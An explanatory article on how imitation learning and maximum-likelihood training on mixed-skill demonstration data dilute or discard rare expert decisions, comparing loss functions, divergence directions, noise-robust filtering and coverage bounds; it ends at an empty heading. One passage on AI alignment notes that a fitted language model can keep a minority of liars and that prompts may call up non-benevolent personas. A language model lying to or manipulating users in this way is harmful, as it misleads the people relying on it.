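# Does training on the decisions of people of mixed skill discard rare expert behaviour?

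## Mixed decision data and what it means to lose the experts

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. A developer trains a model to predict the choices people made in various situations, then uses its predictions as decisions. Large language models begin in much the same way, since they first learn to predict the next word of text written mostly by people. The people behind such records are seldom equally skilled. Ordinary performers usually outnumber experts, often heavily, and it is not obvious what happens to the experts' way of deciding when a developer trains a single model on everyone's decisions.

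Online chess games record the decisions of players of widely varying skill. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict human moves from games on the website Lichess. Chess ratings run from about 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest, and most of the Lichess games come from the middle of the range. Robotics data mixes skill levels too, on a smaller scale. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people steering a simulated robot by remote control. The dataset's makers had graded these operators "Better", "Okay" or "Worse". Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, also vary in skill. In one set of film-review sentences that *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) used for training, the 203 workers' accuracy in choosing between two labels ranged from 0.20, well below the 0.50 expected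 from random guessing, to 0.98.

Standard definitions of imitation learning tend to ignore differences in skill. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) define it as copying one or more "proficient agents", whom they collectively call "the expert". Under this definition, anyone who supplied the data counts as an expert. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, object that most existing methods treat all their sources as equally skilled or close to optimal, although the sources of real data, such as driving data from electric cars, are not.

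### The basic terms

*Demonstrator*, a more neutral word than "expert", means a person or program whose recorded decisions serve as training data. *Expert behaviour* means decisions that score high on a stated measure of quality. The measure has to be stated because the gap between good and bad demonstrators can depend on it. On one of the robot tasks, models trained on 100 recordings from the better operators succeeded 55% of the time within 25 seconds, against 35% for models trained on the worse operators. With a limit of 100 seconds, Guo and colleagues measured 57% and 52%, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in skill was a difference in speed.

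A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each situation x, usually written π(a | x). People have policies even if they could not write them down. If a hundred club players are shown the same chess position, their moves will spread over several options in some proportion.

Pooling the records of several groups produces a *mixture*, in which each group's policy counts according to its share of the data:

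π̄(a | x) = w₁(x) π₁(a | x) + w₂(x) π₂(a | x) + …

Here wᵢ(x) is the fraction of the records of situation x that came from group i. The mixture need not resemble any one person's behaviour. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this point about language models in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, since these models are trained to match the behaviour of a group of people rather than any person in it. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), an early paper on predicting human chess moves, notes a practical consequence for models that output one predicted move per position. Such a model cannot be nearly perfect for players of every level, because players of different skill play different moves.

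*Maximum likelihood* is the most common way to fit a model to such data. It picks the candidate model that gives the recorded decisions the highest probability. Multiplying thousands of probabilities is awkward, so in practice developers minimise the sum of −log π(a | x) over the records, called log loss or cross-entropy, which selects the same model. With natural logarithms, a decision the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula includes the situation x and the action a, but not who acted or how well the action turned out.

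*Behaviour cloning* is supervised training of a policy to predict the demonstrators' actions, usually with this loss. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model, in which the model learns from example answers to prompts, is the same procedure with whole answers as the actions. As Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis explain, an imitation learner sees only the action that the demonstrator took, not the probabilities the demonstrator gave to each possible action. The learner has to infer those probabilities from many separate choices, which matters a good deal for rare behaviour.

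### A running example

In this example, people in a single situation choose among three actions. A is common and mediocre, B is the best, and C is a blunder. Typical people supply 95% of the recorded decisions and experts 5%. The two groups choose as follows.

| | A (mediocre) | B (best) | C (blunder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical people, 95% of the data | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Experts, 5% of the data | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

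The records list only the actions. Nothing in them shows which group a decision came from.

Typical people still find the best action one time in twenty, and experts still blunder one time in fifty. Asking what happens to B is therefore slightly different from asking what happens to the experts, although B is where the two groups differ most. Pan and colleagues drop the division into groups. In their model, each demonstrator draws some decisions from an optimal policy and the rest from a poor one, and a person's expertise is the proportion drawn from the optimal policy. That is probably more realistic than two sharply separate groups, but two groups are enough to show what fitting does to a minority.

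### Four meanings of "discard"

If a user complains that a model trained on these pooled choices has discarded the experts, the complaint could mean any of four things.

The strictest meaning is that the model gives B zero probability, so B would never come up however many times the user sampled. A probability of one in a billion is much the same in practice, so anyone who uses the word this way ought to say how many samples they have in mind.

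A milder complaint is that the model gives B less probability than B's share of the pooled records. Only in that case has the model itself diluted B. Someone who says that training has washed out the experts may well be comparing the model's much lower figure with the experts' own 0.88. Most of that drop came from pooling the records, before any training began.

The user may instead mean that the model never *selects* B. Many systems always take the most probable action instead of sampling from their probabilities. Such a model can give B a probability exactly equal to its share of the data and still never play it, because another action is always more probable. Taking the most probable action works rather like a vote among the demonstrators. Prelec, Seung and McCoy argue in *A solution to the single question crowd wisdom problem* that democratic methods favour information that most people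 share, at the expense of novel or specialised knowledge.

The complaint may instead be that the model's decisions are worse, on average, than an expert's. Measuring this requires a reward r(x, a), a number for how good action a is in situation x. The value of a policy, V(π), is its average reward over the situations that occur and the actions it takes in them, and the loss of expertise is V(expert) − V(model). Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, argue that value is normally what users of language models want. A hard mathematics problem has an enormous number of correct written solutions, and a system needs to produce one of them, not reproduce anybody's distribution over all of them. They aim for a learner whose value is at most a small amount ε below the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator is a mixed crowd, however, this guarantees only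 that the learner's value is at most ε below the crowd's average.

So the title question has no single answer. A model that copied the mixture perfectly would keep B at its full share, but it would still decide worse than an expert on average, because nineteen in twenty of the decisions it copied came from typical people.

A model's most probable answer can also be more accurate than answers sampled from its probabilities. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, older language model, on sentences from simulated experts who each knew only part of a set of invented facts and made independent errors about the rest. Sampled answers were right about as often as the sources were. The most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time, even with 100 sources who each knew only a fifth of the facts. It beat every source because their errors were scattered while their correct answers agreed.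 Independent errors are a demanding condition, and Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions. In the running example, 70% of typical people make the same mediocre choice, so their errors would not cancel out.

### Rare experts, rare situations and rare errors

Good behaviour can be scarce in a dataset because few people are skilled or because the situation that calls for it seldom arises. The running example is of the first kind, since everyone meets the same situation and only a few handle it well. Collecting more data of the same kind would not change the proportion of expert choices, because ordinary choices would increase by the same factor.

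The problem is different when the situation itself is rare. Lawyers may write a tiny part of all the text on the internet but a large part of the text about contract law. In the notation above, their weight wᵢ(x) is small on average but large when x concerns contract law. Abreu and colleagues show, for two specialists, that a model trained on both can outperform each of them only if the specialist who supplies more of the records in a given situation also, on the whole, earns more reward there. Where that holds, the specialists are not a minority in their own field. The only difficulty is that the model has seen few examples from that field, and more data helps with this.

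Many errors are also rare, so frequency alone does not distinguish a rare good decision from a rare bad one. Filtering by frequency may even favour the bad one. In the example, typical people blunder (C) five times as often as they find the best action (B), so a cleaning rule that deleted whatever they do less than one time in ten would delete B and keep C.

*A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) tests whether an image classifier confuses unusual examples with mislabelled ones. In its training sets, 60% of the images were typical, 20% were unusual but correctly labelled, and 20% had scrambled labels. In ordinary training, the model gave the unusual and the mislabelled images the same range of low probabilities, and by the end, ranking the images by probability could not separate the two groups. This is a problem because unusual examples call for more weight or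 more data like them, while mislabelled ones call for less weight or removal.

Further information can help distinguish unusual images from mislabelled ones. When D'souza and colleagues added flipped and cropped copies of the images, the model's probabilities for the unusual ones rose faster than those for the mislabelled ones. *Beyond Loss Values* (2026) reports something similar for difficult images with correct labels. Their loss starts about as high as that of mislabelled images but then falls steadily, whereas the loss on mislabelled images moves erratically. It is doubtful how far this carries over to decisions. An unusual photograph of a horse has one correct label, which a model can eventually learn, but the situation in the running example has three different "labels" in the same dataset. No amount of further training on those records will lead the model to treat B as the only answer.

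### Why it matters which people a model imitates

This question particularly interests researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, because imitation is one proposed way to build a safe system. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states that an agent that imitates well-intentioned human behaviour closely enough should have good intentions too. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a strong version of this idea in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had such control, so a system that took control and let people die out would be a very poor imitation of anyone.

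The drawback of imitation is that it limits ability. According to the 2018 paper, even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise states that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the capability of the humans it copies. If the data come from people of mixed skill, the limit could be near the level of the best of them or near the average, which may determine whether the system is useful enough for anyone to choose it over riskier designs. Developers cannot always solve this problem by keeping only the best decisions. Cohen and Hutter remark, in answering a different objection, that humans in general cannot recognise which actions are optimally planned.

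The people in a training set vary in character as well as skill. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a language model learns to continue the text of every type of person in its training data, and that a given prompt may call up a type that isn't benevolent. Cohen and Hutter's argument rests on what nearly all humans have in common, so it can hold despite a good deal of variety, but it gives less assurance against ordinary lying and manipulation, which plenty of humans practise. Maximum likelihood has no term for either skill or honesty, so whatever allows a fitted model to keep a 5% minority of experts will, other things being equal, also let it keep a 5% minority of liars.

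## How the choice of loss function treats a minority of experts

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, maximum likelihood exactly reproduces the pooled behaviour, including the experts' share of it. Several other common losses do not, and some remove the experts' best action altogether.

### Why maximum likelihood learns the mixture

Suppose the records contain a very large number of decisions made in the same situation x. Each group contributes action a in proportion to its share of the records and how often its members choose a, so the fraction of records that show a is the mixture probability π̄(a | x) defined earlier. A model that receives only situations and actions has nothing else to learn from. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) uses this to defend against copying. The owner switches among several policies, and an outsider who cannot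 see which one is acting will learn only their weighted sum, even from infinite data.

Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these fractions. Leaving out x for brevity, the average log loss of a model π over the records is

L(π) = −Σₐ π̄(a) log π(a) = H(π̄) + KL(π̄ ‖ π).

The first term, H(π̄) = −Σₐ π̄(a) log π̄(a), is the entropy of the records, a measure of how varied they are. The second, KL(π̄ ‖ π) = Σₐ π̄(a) log(π̄(a)/π(a)), is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities lie from the recorded frequencies. Training cannot change the entropy of the data. Minimising log loss is therefore the same as minimising the divergence, as *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) states for the fine-tuning of language models. Since log t is never greater than t − 1,

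−KL(π̄ ‖ π) = Σₐ π̄(a) log(π(a)/π̄(a)) ≤ Σₐ π(a) − Σₐ π̄(a) = 0.

So the divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when π(a) = π̄(a) for every action.

In the running example this gives:

- A: 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.670
- B: 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.88 = 0.0915
- C: 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.2385

The model gives the best action, B, the same probability as its frequency in the data, 0.0915, and so produces it about once in eleven samples. Slightly more than half of that probability (0.0475) comes from typical people, who seldom choose B but make 95% of the decisions. But A is seven times as probable as B and remains the model's top choice.

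Log loss strongly resists the complete removal of B. If a model gives B probability b, a formula in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* puts its excess loss at no less than

0.0915 log(0.0915/b) + 0.9085 log(0.9085/(1 − b)).

That is 0.125 for b = 0.01 and 0.33 for b = 0.001, and it grows without limit as b approaches zero. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model that must give all recorded text a nonzero probability will, as a side effect, also give some probability to text that nobody wrote.

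Diluting the experts' behaviour raises the loss much less than removing it. A model that ignored the experts and copied typical people perfectly would give B a probability of 0.05 and have a loss of 0.844, only 0.015 above the minimum of 0.829. A gap this small may persist when data or model size is limited. General guarantees don't help much here. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, cites Pinsker's inequality, under which an action's probability can fall below its share by at most √(KL/2). For a divergence of 0.015, that allows a shortfall of 0.086, which is nearly all of B's share.

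### Other losses on the same records

Zero-one loss is 0 when the model's chosen action matches the record and 1 when it does not. Always choosing A fails to match 33% of the records and always choosing B fails to match about 91%, so a model gets the lowest loss by choosing A every time. B would give a lower loss than A only if experts supplied more than 45% of the records of this situation.

Zero-one loss is hard to train on directly because small changes to a model usually leave its top choice unchanged. A smooth alternative that has become popular for fine-tuning language models is −π(a), the negative of the probability that the model gave to the recorded action, which papers usually write as −p. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) motivates this loss on the grounds that log loss can lead to overfitting and poor generalisation when the outputs are long. The average of −π(a) over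 the records is −Σₐ π̄(a) π(a), which is lowest when the most frequent action gets all the probability. A model that fully minimised this loss on the running example would play A every time.

Both losses belong to a family that Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, write as (1 − π(a)^α)/α. As α approaches 0 the formula turns into log loss, and at α = 1 it is 1 − π(a), which has the same minimum as −π(a). For values in between, setting the derivatives equal shows that the best model has

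π(a) proportional to π̄(a)^(1/(1 − α)).

The exponent is above 1 for any α above zero, so frequent actions gain probability and rare ones lose it. Lowering the sampling temperature has the same mathematical form. The family is also called generalised cross-entropy, and its recommended setting is 0.7. At that setting, B falls to 0.0013, about a seventieth of its share.

Focal loss has the opposite effect. It multiplies log loss by (1 − π(a))^γ, usually with γ = 2, which puts extra weight on records to which the model assigns low probability. The table shows the result of training with each loss in the running example.

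| Loss | Amount added for a record of action a | A (mediocre) | B (best) | C (blunder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −log π(a) | 0.670 | 0.0915 | 0.2385 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | −(1 − π(a))² log π(a) | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, α = 0.7 | (1 − π(a)^0.7)/0.7 | 0.968 | 0.0013 | 0.031 |
| Plain probability | −π(a) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero-one loss | 0 if a is the model's choice, otherwise 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
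| Log loss with a cutoff at 0.2 | −log π(a) if π(a) ≥ 0.2, otherwise 0 | 0.737 | 0 | 0.263 |

Focal loss raises B above its share, but it also raises the blunder, because it gives rare actions more weight whether or not they are good. In the last row, training is assumed to start from the log-loss solution. The best action, B, begins at 0.0915, below the cutoff, so its records no longer count and the model loses it. The blunder, C, begins at 0.2385 and stays above the cutoff, so the model keeps it.

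Li and colleagues tested log loss, −p and this same cutoff on language models, and the results depended on how thoroughly pretraining had covered the subject. On mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily, ignoring improbable tokens (the word fragments a model predicts) helped a lot. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 22.7 over five benchmarks after training with log loss, 36.5 with −p and 38.2 with the cutoff. In a separate test on a smaller model of the same series, most of the damage under log loss came from the least probable 10% of tokens. The B decisions in the running example are the least probable 9% of the records.

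The results reversed on puzzles made of letters drawn with keyboard characters, which were absent from the models' pretraining. Qwen2.5-7B gave an exactly correct answer 35.2% of the time after training with log loss, and never after training with −p. The training answers were correct, but the model initially gave their tokens an average probability of only about 0.01. Under −p, a record's influence on the model's score for the recorded action is proportional to π(a)(1 − π(a)), where π(a) is the probability the model gives that action. This is tiny when π(a) is that low. Under log loss, the influence is proportional to 1 − π(a), which is then close to its maximum.

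These experiments did not mix demonstrators of different skill, but they show that a loss of this kind can discard correct answers simply because the model gives them low probability. Whether improbable records are mostly noise depends on the model as well as on the data. When Li and colleagues compared models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on general instructions, the preferred loss shifted from log loss towards −p as model size increased. Developers of stronger models may therefore have good reasons to adopt the losses that give the least weight to a minority whose decisions are improbable under the model.

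When decisions are numeric, a model can predict a value that lies between the recorded ones. Suppose 95% of demonstrators choose 10 and 5%, the experts, choose 40. The single prediction with the lowest squared error is the mean, 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 40 = 11.5, which nobody chose. Absolute error is lowest at the median, 10, and the experts would have no influence on that prediction until they supplied half the data. Squared error moves the prediction towards the experts' choice, but if the situation calls for a response as decisive as 40, 11.5 may be no better than 10.

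### Models with a single peak

Minimising squared error assumes a model with only one peak, because it is the same as maximising likelihood with a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) of fixed width. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger with a racing driver who steers sometimes to the left of an obstacle and sometimes to the right. A model that can represent only one peak puts it between the two, so the car hits the obstacle.

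When no available model can match the data, the direction in which one measures the divergence starts to matter:

- Forward KL: KL(π̄ ‖ π) = Σₐ π̄(a) log(π̄(a)/π(a))
- Reverse KL: KL(π ‖ π̄) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/π̄(a))

Maximum likelihood minimises forward KL, which averages over the data and so becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something that people did. Reverse KL averages over the model's actions. It becomes large if the model does things that people never did, but an action that the model never takes adds nothing to the sum, however common it was in the data. Both are zero when the model π equals the mixture π̄, so a model flexible enough to match the mixture reaches the same answer with either loss.

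If the model is a single bell curve whose width can also change, forward KL gives it the mean and total variance of the data, as *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) explains for data with two peaks. In the example of 10 and 40, that means a centre of 11.5 and a standard deviation of about 6.5. Only about one draw in 6,000 from this curve would exceed 35, although one demonstrator in twenty chose 40, so the curve does not usefully cover the experts even though textbooks call this behaviour "mass-covering".

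Training with reverse KL leads the model to copy one group. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that if the groups' behaviours do not overlap and the model must copy exactly one of them, the reverse divergence from copying group i is −log wᵢ, where wᵢ is that group's share. This is 0.05 for the majority at 10 and 3.0 for the experts at 40, so copying the majority gives the lower divergence. If the model can only approximate the groups, its error in fitting the chosen group adds to the total, so copying a minority could give the lower divergence if its behaviour were much easier to fit. Training can also get stuck on whichever peak was nearer at the start.

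For the racing driver, reverse KL is the better choice, since passing on either side is safe. Ke and colleagues found in simulations that a model trained with reverse KL picked one side, while one trained with forward KL steered between the two. They argue that in many tasks imitating any one of the recorded behaviours is enough. That argument fails when the behaviours differ in quality, because reverse KL does not favour the better one. Forward KL does not solve this if the model is very restricted. In the A, B and C example, a model that could copy only typical people or only experts would copy typical people under both measures, because that gives the lower divergence (0.015 against 1.66 for forward KL, 0.012 against 1.75 for reverse).

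The direction of the divergence also partly distinguishes behaviour cloning from adversarial imitation, in which a second network tries to tell the learner's actions from the demonstrator's. According to *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019), cloning minimises forward KL, whereas two well-known adversarial methods, GAIL and AIRL, use divergences that tend more towards picking one peak. Ke and colleagues instead group GAIL with forward KL, as a method that averages across peaks. Direction is an even less reliable guide to whether a method averages across peaks or picks one in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a common later stage in training language models. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that under common settings both directions tend to give a concentrated target distribution.

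For numeric decisions, the simplest fix is to let the model predict a distribution with more than one peak, for example by dividing the range into bins and predicting a probability for each. A model trained with log loss will then assign the bin around 40 its full 5%.

### Training that treats surprising records as errors

Many datasets contain mistakes, such as mislabelled images or slips of a robot operator's hand, and a model trained with log loss reproduces them as faithfully as it reproduces expert decisions. Noise-robust training reduces the influence of records that the model predicts poorly, on the assumption that these are probably the mistakes. *Step-E* (2025) lists several versions. Some cap or truncate the loss on high-loss records, while others, such as Co-teaching, train mainly on the records with the smallest loss.

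These methods fail on the running example. Under the fitted mixture, a record of A has a loss of 0.40, a record of C has 1.43, and a record of B, the best action, has 2.39. A developer who trims the 10% of records with the highest loss will delete every record of B, along with a few blunders.

Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, tested two robust losses for finding wrong labels in image datasets. The "piecewise-zero" loss is log loss, except that a record has no effect when π(a) is below a cutoff. The "blurry" loss is −π(a)^γ log π(a), which pushes the model away from the recorded label when π(a) is below e^(−1/γ). With γ = 0.5 that threshold is 0.135, so the model would learn to avoid B but not C.

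Both losses were better than earlier robust losses at detecting wrong labels in nearly all the experiments. However, at most about 40% of the labels were wrong, so correct labels were in the majority. Pellegrino and colleagues recommend starting with ordinary log loss and switching to piecewise-zero loss after one pass through the data, so that the model does not reject good records before it has learned anything. This would not protect B, because its probability under log loss settles at 0.0915 however long the first stage lasts.

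*Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021) introduced BCND, an influential version for imitation learning designed for operators who occasionally make mistakes. BCND first trains five networks by ordinary behaviour cloning and averages their predictions. In each later round, it trains again on the same records but multiplies each record's log loss by the probability that the previous round's model gave to the recorded action, so less probable actions receive less weight.

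With unlimited data and a flexible model, the first round gives π̄(a), the second gives a policy proportional to π̄(a)², and the fifth gives one proportional to π̄(a)⁵. Sasaki and Yamashina stopped after the fifth round. In the running example, five rounds raise the probability of A to 0.994 and lower the probability of B to about 0.00005, or one sample in 21,000.

BCND works well on the problem it was built for. Sasaki and Yamashina mixed poor actions into the behaviour of simulated walking robots and scored the results on a scale where 0 was random behaviour and 1 was the expert's. In one comparison, averaged over four robots, a single cloned policy scored 0.20, an average of five cloned policies scored 0.44 and BCND scored 0.75.

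"Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations" acknowledges that its method, BCND, will fit the bad behaviour if the highest peak of the mixture lies nearer to that behaviour than to the expert's. This can happen when bad actions are too common or too concentrated. In the paper's experiments, BCND did indeed do worse when the poor policy always took the same action than when its errors were scattered. Scattered errors can be very common without doing harm. In another test, slightly more than half of the pooled actions were random, and BCND still matched the expert on all three robots.

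Such methods need the right action to be more common than any single wrong one, so the usual statement that they need a majority of good data is a little too strict. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives a precise condition in its guarantee for learning from a noisy expert. If at most a fraction α of the decisions are corrupted, and corrupted decisions choose any one action with probability at most ρ, the guarantee requires (1 + ρ)α < 1. Data with only 5% expert decisions could meet this condition if no single action made up more than about 5.3% of everyone else's choices. In the running example, 70% of typical people choose A, which is far above that limit.

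Designers of robust methods still commonly assume that most demonstrations are good. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) assumes that experts provide more than half of the data. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) finds the same assumption in BCND and in two newer methods for filtering robot data, BED and SCIZOR. It warns that the assumption may not hold when the demonstrators are ordinary users, such as older people teaching a robot at home.

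A filter can fail badly when it rejects too much, as a recent robotics experiment shows. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, added random noise to 20% of the recorded states and 20% of the recorded actions of a robot arm picking up an object. Their method treats the most normal-looking samples as clean and uses them to repair many of the others. When the method treated half the samples as clean, the trained robot succeeded 90.5% of the time. The success rate fell to 32.6% when the method treated 40% as clean, and to 3.0% at 30%. BCND reached 53%, barely above the 51% of an ordinary average of five cloned policies.

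Chen and colleagues suggest that a filter that removes unusual samples may discard the grasp, which is essential to the task but brief, since most of a demonstration consists of moving the arm. They therefore judged each sample partly against its nearest neighbours instead of against the whole dataset. This raised the success rate from 86.0% to 91.8%, a gain not much larger than the variation between runs. The collapse at 30% may also be partly due to the model that repairs the data having fewer samples to learn from.

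None of these experiments included a few skilled people outnumbered by many who agreed on a worse choice. Chen and colleagues' noise was random, so the corrupted records had little in common, and a filter could detect them because they were irregular. Typical people consistently choose A, so the records that look irregular are the blunders and the experts' choices.

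## What changes with limited data and limited models

Maximum likelihood reproduces the pooled behaviour exactly only with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, and in practice developers have neither. A small sample may contain no examples of rare expert behaviour, and a limited model may be unable to represent the situations in which it occurs.

### Behaviour that never reaches the sample

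Suppose 0.5% of the decisions in some situation follow an expert method. A developer who records 200 decisions will get one example of it on average, but the chance of getting none is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. If there are none, a model that copies the recorded frequencies gives the method probability zero, even when trained with log loss.

In the running example, the best action, B, makes up 9.15% of decisions, so 200 records of the situation would almost certainly include it. A sample of only ten records would omit B 38% of the time and contain no expert decision 60% of the time. Real datasets may have even fewer than ten records per situation. Most chess positions beyond the opening appear in only one game, so even a huge dataset can contain just one decision for most positions.

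Statisticians call the total probability of everything absent from a sample the *missing mass*. If action a has probability p(a), the expected missing mass after n records is

Σₐ p(a)(1 − p(a))ⁿ,

because an action contributes p(a) whenever all n records miss it. The missing mass is large when rare behaviour is also varied. Imagine experts who supply 5% of the decisions but spread them evenly over 100 actions that nobody else takes. A sample of 200 will contain about ten expert decisions, yet the expected missing mass is 4.5%, which is nine tenths of everything the experts do.

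The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the fraction of records whose action appears exactly once in the sample, so calculating it doesn't require knowing the true probabilities. In the example above, about nine of the 200 records would contain such an action, which gives the correct 4.5%. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) studies the equivalent in text, "monofacts", which occur exactly once in a language model's training data.

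We can know how much is missing without knowing what is missing. A common fix, called smoothing, adds one imaginary record of every possible action before computing the frequencies. With three possible actions and 200 real records, an absent action then gets a probability of 1/203, or about 0.5%. But smoothing gives a brilliant absent action the same probability as an absurd one, and if the actions are whole written answers, there are so many that each gets almost no probability. Neural networks can do better because they use the same parameters in every situation, so a method learned from one chess position may carry over to a position with no records.

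### The coverage profile

A model that has never seen a behaviour may still give it enough probability to turn up in repeated sampling. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask when maximum likelihood achieves this. With π̄ for the distribution behind the data and π̂ for the fitted model, they define the *coverage profile* as

Cov_N(π̄ ‖ π̂) = P[π̄(a | x) / π̂(a | x) ≥ N],

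where x is a random situation and a is a random decision from π̄. This is the fraction of decisions to which the model gives no more than 1/N of their true probability. Despite the name, a high value is bad. The threshold N corresponds to a number of samples, since an answer that has become N times less probable takes about N times as many attempts to appear.

KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so a single extreme case can dominate it. When the expert method is missing from the 200 records, the ratio for that method is infinite and so is the KL divergence, but the coverage profile is only 0.005 for any value of N.

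Chen and colleagues use a two-outcome case of this kind, a Bernoulli model, to show that maximum likelihood can produce a model that covers the data well but has infinite KL divergence. Let p be the share of the rarer outcome and n the number of records. If n is well above 1/p, the fitted frequency of that outcome will very probably be at least p/2, so the model underestimates neither outcome by more than a factor of two. If n is smaller, the model may miss the rarer outcome entirely, but then p is at most of order 1/n. Either way, with probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage profile is at most of order log(1/δ)/n.

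This is reassuring about the data as a whole but not about the experts. The second half of the argument depends on treating the rare outcome as too small to matter. If that 0.5% is everything the experts do, a model could lose all of it and still have a coverage profile of 0.005.

A chain rule in the same paper gives the exchange rate between the two. If experts supply a share w of the records in every situation, the pooled probability of any action is at least w times the experts' probability, and it follows that

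Cov_{N/w}(π_expert ‖ π̂) ≤ (1/w) · Cov_N(π̄ ‖ π̂).

With w = 5%, both factors are 20. To guarantee that the model badly underestimates at most 10% of expert decisions, a developer has to bring the pooled figure down to 0.5%.

### Why coverage can be good when the loss is poor

Developers usually monitor log loss, and a low enough loss does guarantee coverage. For N greater than e (about 2.72), Chen and colleagues prove that

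Cov_N(π̄ ‖ π̂) ≤ KL(π̄ ‖ π̂) / log(N/e).

This bound can be informative for a single decision. A model that ignored the experts in the running example had a divergence of 0.015, so it can underestimate at most 0.4% of decisions by a factor of 100 or more. Over a sequence, however, the divergences of the steps add up. A hundred such decisions have a total divergence of 1.5, and the bound then guarantees a coverage profile of 10% or less only when N is at least e¹⁶, nearly nine million.

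The inequality is close to the best possible for arbitrary models. It is nearly exact for a model that makes one rare behaviour N times less probable and is otherwise accurate. For instance, making a behaviour with a probability of 0.5% a thousand times less probable adds only 0.03 to the average loss.

A model fitted by maximum likelihood is not arbitrary, though, and the main theorem of the paper uses this. For N of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors,

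Cov_N(π̄ ‖ π̂) ≲ (1/log N) · [log 𝒩(ε)/n + ε] + [log 𝒩(c log N) + log(1/δ)]/n.

Here 𝒩(ε) measures the richness of the model class as the number of representative models needed to approximate every model in it to within ε in log-probability. c is a constant, and ε takes the value that minimizes the bound. The first term is the usual statistical error from choosing a model from a rich class using n records, divided by log N, so it shrinks as the number of samples N grows. The second term comes from missing mass and uses only a very coarse count of models, but its log(1/δ)/n part does not depend on N.

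The bound does not depend explicitly on sequence length, unlike general bounds on KL divergence. In this sense coverage "generalizes faster" than cross-entropy. The proof uses the fact that each record whose probability a model underestimates by a factor of N lowers the model's log-likelihood by log N relative to the true distribution. A model with many such records therefore could not have had the highest likelihood.

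Chen and colleagues varied the path length in a path-finding task in which 94% of the problems were easy, 5% followed a rule too hard for the model to learn, and 1% had several acceptable paths. As they increased the paths from 8 to 24 intermediate steps, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. The coverage profile counts a badly underestimated path once, however improbable the model made it.

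Together with the exchange rate above, the theorem implies that the number of records needed to protect a minority grows roughly as one over its share. Extra sampling cannot always make up for too few records, because for any N fixed in advance, some model classes with d parameters have a coverage profile that is still of order d/n at least half the time.

### An experiment in which the loss improved and coverage worsened

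Another path-finding experiment in the paper resembles the problem of outnumbered experts. Chen and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to find paths through layered networks of numbered points. In two of the eight intermediate layers, the path could pass through either an even or an odd point, so each problem had four valid solutions. In 90% of the problems, the demonstrator chose odd points in odd-numbered layers and even points in even-numbered layers. In the other 10%, the demonstrator did the opposite. Each problem contained a clue to which rule applied, but the clue was too complicated for the model to learn during this stage of training.

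During training, the KL divergence fell steadily. The coverage profile improved at first, then got worse in the second half, because the model fitted the common rule better and the rare one worse. For large N, success within N attempts followed the coverage profile more closely than it followed KL. A developer who followed the standard practice of keeping the version with the lowest loss would have kept one that was worse for repeated sampling than an earlier version.

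If the model must treat all problems alike, giving each rule probability 0.5 underestimates the right path by a factor of two in every problem. Matching the data, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33 but underestimates the right path by a factor of ten in the rarer problems. The coverage profile at N = 5 therefore rises from zero to 10%, even though the model matches the data and the minority keeps its exact share of the mixture.

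Chen and colleagues propose using a tournament instead to choose among saved versions of a model. The developer compares each version with every other version and computes the fraction of held-out records to which the other version gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the version whose largest fraction is smallest. In the experiment, this method picked better versions than choosing the one with the lowest KL divergence.

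### Models that cannot tell situations apart

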